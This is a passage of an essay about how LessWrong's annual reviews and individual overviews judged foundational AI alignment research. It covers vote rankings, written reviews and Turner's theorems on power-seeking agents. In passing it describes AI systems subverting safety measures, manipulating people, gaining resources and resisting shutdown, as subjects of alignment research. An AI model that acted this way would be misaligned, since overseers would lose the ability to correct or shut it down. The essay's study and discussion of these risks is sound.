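But foundational posts gained little from the new interest in AI. The top three posts of 2022 were two gloomy pieces by Yudkowsky, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* and *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, and a response by Christiano, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. All three are arguments about how dangerous AI is and what anyone can do about it, rather than reports of experiments. Readers plainly still cared what Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thought, but they gave more votes to MIRI's view of the danger than to the kind of theory it had been working on.

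Experiments did better among the posts of 2023. *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which tests ways of using a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, came first, and two more experimental posts came 18th and 19th. By a rough count from the titles, though, the top 50 included only three experimental posts, the same number as foundational ones. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a well-known study by the AI company Anthropic of what goes on inside a language model, came 74th. Two fairly technical foundational posts ranked above it. Demski's *FixDT*, on agents whose beliefs about their own actions can be self-fulfilling, came 57th, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, came 70th. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* had come 73rd the year before. Both Anthropic posts linked to papers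 hosted elsewhere, which may have reduced their votes.

The dates also fit poorly. Posts from 2021, written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, were already doing worse than those from 2020. Voting on them began after its release, so the new interest in AI could have affected the result. But the top ten for 2021 included essays on evidence, reputation and pricing favours, and its four posts on AI reported no experiments.

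### Who was voting

The number of voters also grew, from 59 in the first review to 211 in the third and 333 in the review of 2022 posts. Only 121 of the 333 had the 1,000 karma that the first review required to vote. If newcomers cared less about theory, their votes could have lowered the ranking of theory posts.

Giving high-karma users' votes triple weight probably didn't change the ranking of foundational agency posts much. According to the 2022 results, 121 high-karma users cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes, or 56 percent. Triple weight raises their share to roughly 79 percent if they and the other voters voted with similar strength. But in the 2020 Review, the two groups' top tens had nine posts in common, and differed only because *The ground of optimization* and a post on another subject swapped 10th and 11th place. One commenter on the 2020 results had expected high-karma users to favour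 technical alignment posts, but the report those users ranked first was a forecast of AI progress rather than work on agent foundations.

But high karma is a poor proxy for expertise. The separate tally of Alignment Forum users' votes in the first review gives a better comparison. These users were among the 59 voters, so subtracting their totals from the overall scores leaves everyone else's votes. The last column below comes from that subtraction.

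| Foundational post, 2018 | Overall rank | Alignment Forum users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedded Agents* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Toward a New Technical Explanation* | 6 | Joint 6 | Joint 22 |
| *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* | 13 | 5 | Joint 44 |
| *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* | 22 | Joint 19 | 25 |
| *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* | 48 | Joint 21 | 57 |

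*Embedded Agents* would still have come first without the 101 points it received from specialists. It would have had 108 points, against 102 for *The Rocket Alignment Problem* and 76 for the third post. The lead over second place is small enough to be noise, but the lead over third is too large for that.

In *Coherence arguments*, Shah argued that the theorems behind expected-utility theory don't show that a capable AI will pursue goals, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Most of the post's support came from specialists, with Alignment Forum users supplying 53 of its 76 points, and everyone else ranked it in the bottom half. The two groups differed even more on *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?*, a neighbouring post that asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an optimiser with aims of its own. Specialists ranked it 10th, and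 everyone else ranked it joint 60th.

Alignment Forum users also ranked other AI posts higher than voters overall did. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which proposes a definition of the field's subject, came 46th overall and 13th among these users, and an essay on whether AI progress will be sudden came joint 23rd overall and eighth among them. They seem to have favoured posts about their own field in general, not foundational posts in particular.

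At least one of the organisers had doubted from the start that such posts belonged in the review. During nominations for the first review, *Good posts you might want to nominate in the 2018 Review* listed about 30 posts that its author had liked but not nominated. AI alignment posts were in a separate section, because the author felt poorly placed to nominate technical work and hoped others would. The author then added a note that alignment posts without implications for human rationality "aren't important to go through this review process", and that the team would probably create another way to review them. The author also worried that including a short post on different types of infinity might mean including every high-level discussion of mathematics.

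The results mostly fit that note. Non-specialists ranked *Toward a New Technical Explanation* fairly high. It revises an older essay by Yudkowsky on what makes a belief good, a subject that matters to anyone trying to think clearly. A question about minimal circuits doesn't have that relevance for non-specialists.

### Pictures, introductions and proofs

The first review also allows a test of legibility, meaning how easily an outsider can tell what a work claims and whether it succeeded. *Embedded Agents* and *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* are both hand-drawn, but the first introduces its subject and the second explains a specific mathematical result. The result is a way of assigning probabilities that prevents someone from manipulating a reasoner's confidence in an unproved claim by choosing which proofs to show it. This is at least as technical as the argument in *Coherence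 arguments*, yet specialists and everyone else ranked *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* within a few places of each other. Pace noted in *2018 Review* that it was also the only one of the 75 posts without a negative vote.

Two illustrated posts are a tiny sample, and Demski helped make both, but the results for the next two years look similar. The highest-ranked foundational post of 2019, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, is a short story about a prediction machine whose forecasts change what happens. Two of the six foundational posts from 2020 have "Introduction" in their titles. The 2021 follow-up on infra-Bayesianism, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism: a formal theory of naturalized induction*, finished 51st.

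The theorems of 2021 ranked even lower. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem*, about what information survives over long distances, ranked 105th. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, his repair of an old claim that a good controller must contain a model of what it controls, ranked 106th. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* ranked 85th the following year.

This suggests a partial explanation for the drop after 2020. Authors can introduce a framework only once, and the introduction may receive votes meant for the later work too. *Embedded Agents* opened a long series, and some of its voters probably meant to reward all of it. By 2021, several of the same people were publishing the later and harder instalments. Their research may have been as good as before, or better, but harder for most readers to follow.

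Not every explanatory post ranked well. *Logical induction for software engineers*, which explains MIRI's best-known result to programmers, came 109th in 2022, and *A Quinean proof of Löb's theorem, for an easier cartoon guide* came 149th. In 2021, *Saving Time*, which gives the informal motivation for *Finite Factored Sets*, finished 35 places below that technical post.

*Natural Latents: The Math*, by Wentworth and David Lorell, is the hardest case for the legibility explanation, because it consists largely of definitions and proofs yet came 17th out of 209. A natural latent is a quantity that captures what several parts of a system have in common. Once you know it, you learn nothing more about one part by looking at another, and you can work it out without seeing every part. The temperature of a gas is a rough example. If such a quantity exists, two agents that divide up the world differently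 can, under certain conditions, still translate it between them.

*Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, by the same two authors, sets out the kind of diagram rules that their proofs rely on. Readers of one post could probably follow the other, but the Bayes nets post came 96th. The natural latents post probably ranked higher because readers already knew what natural latents were for. Wentworth had been writing about natural abstractions for years, and the critique that came 14th in the same review had given readers another reason to care whether the mathematics worked. The rules for Bayes nets are useful mainly to someone who already wants to prove something with them.

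He was also a popular author by then. His less technical *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* had come ninth the year before, and the review sums voters' scores, which favors widely read authors. The ranks can't distinguish this explanation from the one about purpose. But popularity alone would have lifted the post on Bayes nets too, so it can't be the full explanation.

Difficult posts outside agent foundations can also do well when readers already care about the subject. *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, the transcript of a long argument between two well-known people in the field, made the top ten in 2021. In *Prizes for the 2021 Review*, the organiser who awarded them called it "fairly hard to read" and said it had no easily digestible takeaways. Voters seem to have tolerated difficulty when they could see why the question mattered, which a proof alone does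 not show.

### The low rank of *Thoughts on Human Models*

In 2019 Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant published *Thoughts on Human Models*, which argued that it may be dangerous to build advanced AI that models people. Most proposals for safe AI depend on such models, because the system has to learn what people want. But a system that understands people well is also better able to manipulate them. The post ranked well down the list, although Garrabrant had also co-written *Embedded Agents*, which won the year before. It is not included in the counts above because it is more about strategy than theory.

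In the discussion under *2019 Review*, a colleague of Garrabrant's was sad and surprised, and called the post one of the five or so most important on LessWrong in the past five years for people working on AI safety and machine learning. Garrabrant was also sad but not surprised, since he had been pushing the idea at conferences for a few years without much success. He guessed that it hadn't caught on because people who heard that nearly every concrete plan shared a possible flaw asked what to do instead and got no real answer.

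He wondered whether even an unrealistic plan would have helped, and sketched one. Researchers would develop a theory of agency good enough to build something safe with unlimited computing power. Meanwhile, an AI limited to science and engineering would figure out how to turn Jupiter into a computer, and the researchers could then run the safe design on it. But he said people would then argue about how unrealistic the plan was and ignore the question he wanted them to ask.

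One critic confirmed part of his guess, saying the post would have been more exciting with an alternative, but disputed most of its arguments. For example, the post argued that people can check an AI's behaviour against their own preferences more independently if the AI has not learned from those preferences. The critic thought this mattered far less than getting the design right, and that a system that passed the check would need to know something about people anyway. The critic accepted the point about manipulation, but wanted posts like this to make a full case for their importance instead of "gesturing vaguely at ways things could go poorly". Some voters may have marked the post down for the same reasons, in which case its low rank was fair.

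Garrabrant then conceded that the post had probably failed to convey his real reason, which was that he thought it would be very hard to separate safe from dangerous reasoning about people. A rule that lets the system think about transistors but not about people at all might be simple enough for humans to check, even if the system is much more capable than they are.

The critic described an AI trained on feedback from an automated procedure that it had no incentive to manipulate, and asked what would change if a person gave exactly the same feedback. Garrabrant agreed that nothing would change in so simple a case. In harder cases, he said, training would reward the AI for predicting a person across a wide range of questions, and being able to predict people is close to being able to manipulate them. The critic replied that this depends on the task, since an AI that learns to design transistors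 has much less reason to study people than one that learns to sell things. They had agreed to hold a moderated discussion.

All of this came after the vote. Someone pointed out that a written review supporting the post might have started the argument in time, and the colleague agreed. The colleague had been short of time, had felt unqualified because they were not an alignment researcher, and had thought it improper to post a review that only asked for votes. The colleague wrote that a low rank would have been easier to accept if people had first argued over human models and found the case unconvincing.

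## What written reviews of foundational posts did

Unlike *Thoughts on Human Models*, other theory posts received written argument from reviewers. The best of these reviews clarified what a post meant or how broadly its claim applied. They did less to catch technical mistakes. In the clearest case of a false mathematical claim, two readers had found the error before the post came up for review.

### An argument over one word

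Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published *Realism about Rationality* in September 2018 to explain why he doubted agent foundations. He asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can write exact equations for momentum and prove things about it. Biologists need the idea of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Realists about rationality, in Ngo's sense, think intelligence is more like momentum, and they tend to expect a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal decision theory. Ngo leaned towards thinking it is more like fitness, because intelligence looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He said he was explaining his position more than justifying it.

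If Ngo was right, much agent foundations research may be aimed at something that does not exist. Abram Demski, who did this kind of research at MIRI, criticized the post in his review. He did not believe in one true rationality or one true decision theory either, so realism could not be his reason for doing the work. He did it because he was still confused about what agency and intelligence are, and he thought AI safety looked fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted. His main objection was that the word "realism" was unclear, and he thought Ngo had described a straw man of the intended view.

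Rohin Shah then tried to work out what Demski did believe. He suggested three claims: that researchers can learn more about ideal agents than they already know, that this would help them build AI systems they understand better, and that it would happen in time to affect real systems. Demski accepted the first, half accepted the second and rejected the third. His view was closest to another of Shah's suggestions, that current ways of building AI are so likely to end badly that theory is still the best option, even though it is unlikely to work. This disagreement was more useful than the one they had started with, because they could argue about deadlines and about how bad the alternatives are without first settling whether rationality is "real".

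Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher who had taken part in the same thread, was glad that something like the post existed but called it "not fit for purpose" in his review. He had concluded that he, Shah and Demski disagreed at least partly because they had understood the term differently. Shah thought that if realism were false, a theory of rationality would be about as real as the theory of liberalism, a loose body of ideas that nobody would try to prove theorems about. Demski was thinking of something more like population genetics, which has plenty of equations even though its models are heavily simplified. Someone could reject realism in Demski's sense and still expect useful mathematics, which would be much harder in Shah's sense.

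Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, disputed the conclusion itself. She argued that a theory should be about as simple as its subject allows, and that a general subject is often simpler than any one example of it. A general theory of planets, for instance, should be simpler than a detailed description of Earth. Likewise, a general theory of intelligence could be fairly simple even if the human brain is full of evolutionary accidents.

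Ngo welcomed Demski's review, saying it had exposed flaws and unclear passages in the post. He conceded that he had conflated understanding how something functions with understanding its nature. He also told readers, in a note at the top of the post, that one of his later comments summarised his point better. By then he thought the core disagreement was about how much the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence can tell us about the AI systems people are actually worried about. The reviews and the surrounding thread had improved the question but not answered it. According to the wiki entry *Something like realism about rationality*, people working on AI safety still disagree about what the disagreement is.

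The voter who spent 465 of 500 points against the post gave Ngo nothing comparable to work with. In the comments under *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, one person suspected that the voter had accidentally cast such a strong vote by marking this post "No", ignoring everything else and letting the software scale up the result. Someone else replied that the software multiplied points by six at most, so a lone "No" could become a vote of −6 but not the −30 this voter cast. The voter very probably chose −30 on purpose, but we can't tell from the number whether they objected to the word, the argument or the conclusion.

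Ngo now endorses something very close to the realism he had criticised. He did not mention the reviews in the comment announcing this change.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Alignment researchers had argued for years that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, because both would help it achieve that goal. They call this instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) set out to prove a version of it, and he explained the result in a LessWrong post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

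A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simple model of an agent's choices. It has a set of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that earn the most reward over time, usually giving less weight to later rewards.

In one of Turner's examples, the agent can eat candy now or wait. If it waits, it can then eat chocolate or hug a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug are final states, so the agent stays in whichever one it reaches. Suppose every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that cares about the distant future wants to end up in the best of the three final states, and each is equally likely to be the best. It can reach two of them only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for two-thirds of the possible rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step just compares candy with waiting, so waiting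 is optimal for half of them.

Turner defined the power of a state as how well an optimal agent can do from there, averaged over the possible rewards. The best of n random rewards between 0 and 1 is n/(n+1) on average. An agent that has eaten the candy has one future left and can expect 1/2. An agent that has waited still has two futures and, if it is patient, can expect about 2/3. Waiting therefore gives the agent more power, and most goals favour it. Shutdown, like eating the candy, leaves the agent with only one future.

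The original post wrongly claimed, without conditions, that optimal agents tend to seek power. In *2019 Review Rewrite*, Turner explained that he had misinterpreted one of his results, that Kosoy and Shah had pointed this out, and that he had quickly amended the post and published an explanation. He had wondered whether the general claim might still be true for some other reason, but later found a counterexample.

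The counterexample relies on the fact that averages take extreme values less often than single rewards do. In an invented example, each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. One action leads to a single state, where the agent stays forever. The other lets the agent choose between two loops of 100 states each and repeat the chosen loop forever. The second action gives the agent more power, because it can pick the better loop and expect about 0.92 per step, against 0.9 for the single state. But a loop of 100 states almost never averages much more than 0.9, while the single state has a reward of 1 nine times out of ten. A patient agent should therefore choose the single state about 90 percent of the time, even though it has less power there. Turner's own example, also in *2019 Review Rewrite*, relies on the same fact.

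### What Wentworth's review added

John Wentworth's review of Turner's post called it excellent and accepted its definition of power and its proofs. But he objected to modeling the world as a Markov decision process, which treats the whole state of the world as one object with no parts and so can't show which features of a world make agents compete for power. He preferred a network of separate variables, some of which the agent controls.

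Wentworth gave the example of a strategy game in which players constantly build and lose units. Over a long game, a few resource counts determine most of what happens, because players can turn resources into anything else. Players with different plans for the distant future will therefore fight over the same resources. Wentworth thought this feature determines whether instrumental convergence occurs in any world, and that one could describe it without mentioning agents. He expected the result to agree with Turner's definition, but also to explain where the power comes from.

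Turner agreed with Wentworth. He compared his own theorems to results in algebra that reveal a lot about an object's internal structure once you know its size, but help less when the size is hard to find. He also corrected a step in one of Wentworth's earlier posts. Wentworth had written that an agent with no goals nearby cares only about the summary of nearby things that affects what happens far away. Turner replied that some agents don't care even about that. The simplest example is an agent that values every outcome equally.

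Wentworth then explained that he hoped to apply the idea to theorems about consistent decisions. These theorems usually assume a resource like money, which agents can always use more of, and count a decision as inconsistent if it wastes that resource. He wanted to derive the resource instead of assuming it. If agents can control distant events only through the same few variables, an agent that gives up control of those variables for nothing wastes something it would need for nearly any distant goal.

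Turner wrote that he always hopes for reviews like this on his academic papers and rarely gets them. But it is hard to find a correction in his work that came from it. In the year before the review, he had spent several hundred hours extending the theorems and rewriting the paper. The new version of the post gave conditions under which the claim does hold. He thanked six people for comments on it, including Kosoy but not Wentworth. Another researcher, Andrew Critch, had asked what exactly was "converging" in instrumental convergence. This led Turner to switch to "robustly instrumental", but he switched back when nobody else adopted it. He also said that a very negative conference review had pointed out real shortcomings, which he had since fixed.

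Turner said he had rewritten the post for the 2019 Review. Wentworth proposed further research, which a referee checking a finished proof might not have done. The later changes Turner noted on the post went in other directions. By July 2021 his theorems no longer required the rewards of different states to be independent, and his next paper dropped the assumption that agents act optimally.

Other readers were less satisfied. One objected that the paper neither gave a simple description of the MDPs its main claim covered nor explained why they mattered, and thought nobody should cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Another pointed out that the same theorems could be reassuring, since optimal agents that keep their options open will perhaps avoid irreversible changes. Someone replied that an agent moving through a branching tree keeps its options open only until it uses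 them, and always ends at the tip of a branch with none left.

In May 2023, more than two years after the review, Turner added a warning to his own post. He now considered it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what rewards do when people train an AI. This was a far harsher judgement of the post's significance than Wentworth's. *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, also examines what bearing such theorems have on the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence.

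### A specialist who kept reviewing

Kosoy is a useful test case for how an expert uses the annual review, because she reviewed theory posts in several years and clearly had the skill to check proofs. When Pace announced the first results in *2018 Review Voting Results*, he named her and Filan among those who had written the most upvoted reviews, and said that several reviews had substantially changed his mind.

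Her correction of Turner was purely a judgement of detail, but she made it outside the review. In her review of *Realism about Rationality*, she also judged whether a claim held up, though this claim was philosophical. She argued that messy examples do not rule out a clean general theory, and did not ask whether the post was worth having.

In the 2023 Review, she reviewed a post that criticised the usual ways of deriving expected-utility theory from axioms. She wrote that she had heard many such arguments before and that they were "never especially useful", this one included. This is mainly a judgement about the post's significance. She then restated the argument the post was attacking: capable agents avoid strategies that are worse whatever happens, so by some theorem they must maximise expected utility, so they must pursue goals. Restating the steps at least lets the post's author check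 whether the reviewer has understood that argument.

Kosoy also reviewed Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which makes a similar case, and again began by laying out the argument. Filan's review of that post judged both its details and its significance, as a good referee's report might. He thought the main claim was true and that the first section proved it, but that the title was too strong. He counted simple points as coherence arguments, such as that nobody can talk a sensible agent into handing over unlimited money for nothing, and he thought those do imply some pursuit of goals. He still considered the post important because it limits which arguments can validly support fear of goal-directed AI.

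Both Kosoy and Demski had a stake in what they were reviewing. Kosoy's research assumes that a mathematical theory of rational agents is possible, and Ngo's post gave reasons for doubting Demski's whole line of work. In a small field, the people best able to judge a theory post are often those whose own research it supports or threatens. A journal editor can add a second referee from outside, but in the annual review people choose what to review, so it is left to chance whether the reviewers are balanced.

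### Authors reviewing themselves

LessWrong also encourages authors to review their own posts. One finalist in the 2023 Review described a notification with suggested questions, including whether the author still endorsed the post and what further work they wanted to see. Authors can answer these questions well because they know what they tried next and what they no longer believe. Turner's account of his error is more candid than most published corrections.

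Most self-reviews were less searching. Shah wrote that he still thought his argument about coherence was sound and important, and that he was somewhat sad it was still needed, because he did not think the community believed it yet. Filan still endorsed *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, though he did not think about it much. He saw its main contribution as asking what definition of an optimiser would avoid the post's counterexamples. Another author, reviewing a little-noticed post for the 2024 Review, regretted not having made it more formal and said that Demski had read it and told him it looked totally correct. This made an expert's private check public, but only in one sentence, written by the person with the most to gain from a favourable verdict.

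Authors can also be too hard on themselves. Turner (username TurnTrout) reviewed *Towards a New Impact Measure*, his earlier post on how to stop an AI from causing large side effects, and wrote that he had spent much of the year thinking about how badly he had explained the idea. In the comments, another reviewer felt bad about adding a second negative review to Turner's own, but thought readers needed one from somebody else because authors may have distorted views of their work. A different commenter was much more positive, saying that Turner had taken the approach further than they had thought possible.

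### Twenty reviews compared

A sample of twenty reviews gives a rough idea of how typical these exchanges were. Nine come from the first annual review, four from the second and seven from later years. To reach twenty, the sample includes more kinds of post than the rankings above did. It covers general theories of agents and of belief, arguments about whether such theories are possible, Turner's posts on power and side effects, and proposals about what goals a safe agent should have. It excludes reviews that open with a summary and no verdict, including Kosoy's review of the coherence post.

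A review counts as judging detail if the reviewer says whether a particular claim, definition or argument is sound. It counts as judging significance if the reviewer says whether the post is useful or important. Saying only that a post is right, or that its author still agrees with it, does not count as judging detail. For example, a reviewer in *Reviews (All Years)*, LessWrong's running list, called a post on algorithmic information theory correct and its point important, so the review counts only as judging significance. The classification is based on the opening passage of each review, so it can miss later objections.

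| Who wrote the review | Significance only | Detail, with or without significance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post's author | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Someone else | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Ten of the twenty reviews went into detail, and eight of those also judged significance. So these reviewers did rather better than Shah's prediction that people would just repeat old disagreements. All ten pointed to something specific, such as an ambiguous term, an overstated title or an unstated assumption. A reviewer of one proposal for a safe agent noticed that the agent would not react to dangers that arise too fast for its owner to give instructions. Only one of the ten, Turner's self-review, concerned a mathematical claim that turned out to be false, and it recorded a mistake that Kosoy and Shah had already found.

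Outsiders went into detail in nine of their 14 reviews, compared with one of six for authors. If the two groups were equally likely to go into detail, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

The sample is too small and uneven to say much about the annual review as a whole. Even in a random sample of twenty reviews, a count of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent, and having no review that found a new mathematical error would be consistent with one review in seven finding one. This sample was not random. Six reviews concern two posts, *Realism about Rationality* and Turner's post on power, and at least nine come from four people, Filan, Kosoy, Turner and Wentworth. Another reader might also sort some of the mixed reviews differently.

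Reviewers might find few false theorems because many of these posts contain no theorem, and checking the ones that do is slow. In *2019 Review Voting Results*, Ray and habryka singled out two people for "epistemic spot check" reviews, which test a post's claims, and noted that these often take more effort. Careful readers may also have reported a post's mistakes in the comments before it comes up for review, as Kosoy and Shah did with Turner's.

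## Agenda overviews written as personal judgement, up to 2022

The annual review judges single posts, but donors and newcomers need to compare whole agendas. A correct theorem can be part of an unproductive agenda. Until 2023, most public comparisons of agendas came from individuals who read what they could and gave their own opinion.

### An analyst's report for donors

In *Larks's Quick takes* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Larks ended the longest-running series of this kind, six yearly reviews of AI safety organisations. Each review compared organisations' research output for the year with their budgets, to help donors decide where to give. Larks likened the job to a securities analyst's. The reviews dealt almost entirely with papers because it was hard to say who deserved credit for outreach. They counted only the past year's work, so MIRI got no credit in 2017 for logical induction,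 which had been a large part of Larks's reason for endorsing MIRI in 2016.

Larks wrote in the 2017 review that backing MIRI's agent foundations work required considerable belief in MIRI's long-term vision. The work rarely had any local application, which made its quality "hard to independently judge". When Larks asked for the year's top achievements, MIRI pointed to posts on its own forum, including some that posed and solved a problem about agents that model each other. Larks treated these as work in progress and put off reviewing them until MIRI turned them into papers. 2017 looked like a poor year for MIRI on papers alone, but its output might have been speeding up if the forum posts were counted.

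Larks read some papers closely enough to argue with them. In one, Critch considers two parties with different beliefs who must agree on goals for a shared AI, and concludes that the AI should give more and more weight to the party whose beliefs prove more accurate. Larks thought this cast doubt on one of the paper's assumptions, since people negotiating over an AI would want it to use what it learns on their behalf, not to ignore them for having been wrong. But Larks wrote that a paper by Kosoy on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements seemed impressive and "I didn't really understand it", a response that would allow a journal editor to ask another referee.

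Larks gave introductions less credit than LessWrong's voters did. Reviewing 2018, Larks praised the *Embedded Agency* series as very intuitive, but said that little of it would be new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers. The voters later ranked the series' opening post first.

In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private by default. Larks then had to assess an organisation that planned to spend about $4.8 million the next year and had published "essentially nothing". Donating on trust would invite abuse, while refusing would push researchers to reveal results they thought dangerous. As a solution, Larks considered having major donors read the secret work and vouch for it, but knew of no such arrangement.

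Larks stopped writing the reviews because they took so much time, conflicts of interest had built up, and large funders had left small donors with few useful choices. Larks later described the work as somewhat painful and said it was never clear how many people it helped. The reviews got a lot of karma, but so did posts that took much less effort. On the EA Forum, Larks's last review has 176 points, and a one-minute link post about Sam Altman's firing from OpenAI has 133.

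### About three hours per agenda

In the same week of August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland tried to cover the whole field for readers rather than donors in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022). Its 24 main entries range from OpenAI and DeepMind to one person's summer project. It also lists earlier attempts, including Larks's reviews and a critique by MIRI's Nate Soares of other groups' plans.

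Larsen wrote about 85 percent of the document, mostly during a summer training programme for alignment researchers where John Wentworth mentored him. He said he had learned an immense amount from talking to Wentworth and the other participants. Larsen and his co-author spent about 75 hours on the document, or roughly three hours per entry. By comparison, Greiffenhagen's editors reported that refereeing one paper took days or weeks.

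A typical entry describes the problem a group is working on and what the group is doing about it, sometimes with a guess at the motivation, and then gives at least one author's opinion under a separate label. A table at the top lists staff numbers and starting dates. The authors warned that no group had endorsed its entry, and that an entry's length reflected how much they knew, not how good the work was. They called the opinions independent impressions and held many of them only loosely.

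Several entries cover more than one project, so there are about 35 separate pieces of work. Lifland gave his own opinion on 14 of them. The others have only Larsen's opinion, and in a few cases he says he does not know the research well enough to judge it.

### Verdicts on the theorists

Five entries or parts of entries deal mainly with theories of agents and their decisions.

| Work | Larsen's verdict | Lifland's verdict |
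|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and Demski, agent foundations at MIRI | "Wonderful work", but unlikely to connect with the real world in time | None |
| Kosoy, infra-Bayesianism | Under 10% likely to connect with deep learning in time; by far the best direction if alignment needs a formal understanding of AI | None |
| Wentworth, selection theorems | Promising, both for theory and for current neural networks | None |
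| Center on Long-Term Risk, game theory and decision theory | Under 10% likely that this kind of theory helps with alignment | Sceptical, without having engaged with it much |
| Future of Humanity Institute, causal models of incentives | Had not read it in depth; did not see why causality should be the focus | None |

The entry on Garrabrant and Demski is about 60 words long, including the verdict. It lists their topics and calls Cartesian frames a big advance, but does not explain what a Cartesian frame is.

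Kosoy's entry is more than 500 words long and starts from the premise that if nobody knows how to solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, people are still confused about the problem itself. Chess, for example, became clearer once people understood that a machine could in principle search every line of play, although no machine could finish the search. Kosoy therefore wants to solve alignment in theory first and make the solution efficient later. One obstacle is that an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent. Infra-Bayesianism deals with this by letting the agent's beliefs be imprecise, so it can reason with a rough model of itself.

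The entry then describes how an extension of the theory could identify agents. To find out whether the universe is running a certain program, ask whether the physical world would be different if the program had given a different output. The theory is also meant to tell whether a program is an agent and, if so, what it wants. Kosoy's proposal for a safe AI uses this in four steps:

1. Find all the agents that existed before the AI.
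2. Discard those that are too powerful or unlike humans.
3. Work out what the remaining agents want.
4. Give the AI a combination of those goals.

Larsen's one specific objection was that the theory implies an AI's goals must always favour running more computations, even ones that involve suffering. He also credited the theory with solving a core problem of embedded agency, which is that the real world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses an agent can consider. Both points address the theory's content, but the entry does not check any of the proofs.

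The figure of under 10 percent depends mostly on Larsen's forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, rather than on a judgement of the mathematics. His median estimate was about ten years, and he said he would be much more optimistic about this kind of theory if there were more time. Lifland, in another entry, gave a median of 25 to 30 years and only a 10 to 15 percent chance within ten. By Larsen's reasoning, someone with Lifland's forecast should think better of Kosoy's agenda, but Lifland gave no opinion on it.

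Larsen did not apply the same test to Wentworth. The entry summarises Wentworth's plan as sorting out the confusion about agency, then building an AI that learns human values, then a blank third step, then profit, all before AI kills everyone. Wentworth was still on the first step, but Larsen did not estimate whether he would finish in time. This may be because Wentworth's ideas about abstraction and modularity could help people understand existing neural networks, which would make the deadline matter less. It may also be because Wentworth was Larsen's mentor, which the overview mentions in its introduction but not in Wentworth's entry. The overview also cites Wentworth for an objection to another group's plan.

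The low estimate in the entry on the Center on Long-Term Risk applies to "logic/mathy/decision theory stuff" in general, which presumably includes much of Garrabrant and Demski's work. Someone who reads only the entry on them will see the praise and a mild doubt about timing, but not the low estimate.

Larsen was more critical of how MIRI presented its case. He wanted MIRI to use fewer metaphors and to explain why alignment needs mathematics "instead of a dialogue about rockets", evidently a reference to *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. Larks had enjoyed that dialogue but doubted it would convince outsiders.

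### Corrections in public

The authors expected to get things wrong and said they were relying on Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. By their last edit on 9 October, about six weeks after the post appeared, they had changed entries in response to people at several of the groups. A member of the LessWrong team who wanted to feature the post waited for the revisions to settle first.

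DeepMind's entry improved the most. Larsen had written that he didn't know much about its technical alignment work. Rohin Shah replied with a list of what the teams there were doing, and a colleague added corrections. Based on these explanations rather than any new results, Larsen revised his verdict. He called the work promising and said it tackled what he saw as the core difficulties, including "foundational research understanding agents".

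The entry on the Center on Long-Term Risk received the most correction of any theory entry. Jesse Clifton, who worked there, objected that "foundational game theory research" misdescribed the centre's scope. The overview gained a note listing the centre's other work but kept the phrase in the table at the top. Another researcher from the centre disputed the claim that its staff thought transparency between AI systems was good for cooperation, saying that transparency has costs as well as benefits. The final version says only that transparency "can increase cooperation".

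A reader also questioned a claim that Wentworth's natural abstractions hypothesis, which is about shared concepts, almost certainly does not hold for ethics. The writer explained that he had meant that intelligent agents do not all end up with the same goals. The reader pointed out that an AI could share the human concept of ethics without being motivated by it. The final text omits the claim and discusses shared concepts and shared goals separately, which removes a confusion that could have misled newcomers about what the hypothesis means.

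The final text credits no correction to Garrabrant, Demski, Kosoy or Wentworth. One reader pointed out that Kosoy's entry stopped mid-sentence, and the authors completed it. The theorists may have found their entries accurate, or may not have read them. A journal would have had a similar problem, because its editor need not consult everyone a survey article describes, but the editor could have sent the article to a specialist in each area.

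One reader also asked who the authors were, what research they tended to like and which of the people surveyed they had met, the kind of disclosure that journals usually require. Both authors answered. The overview notes that Lifland used to work at Ought, one of the organisations he assessed. The field is so small that reviewers can easily become colleagues of the people they review. Larsen later worked at MIRI as a safety researcher, according to the notes for Soroush Pour's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show*.

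### Who got a full entry

One commenter complained that the entry on DeepMind's alignment staff, more than 20 people working over many years, was slightly less detailed than the entries on Team Shard, a small group that had existed for a few months, and infra-Bayesianism, which was largely one person's work.

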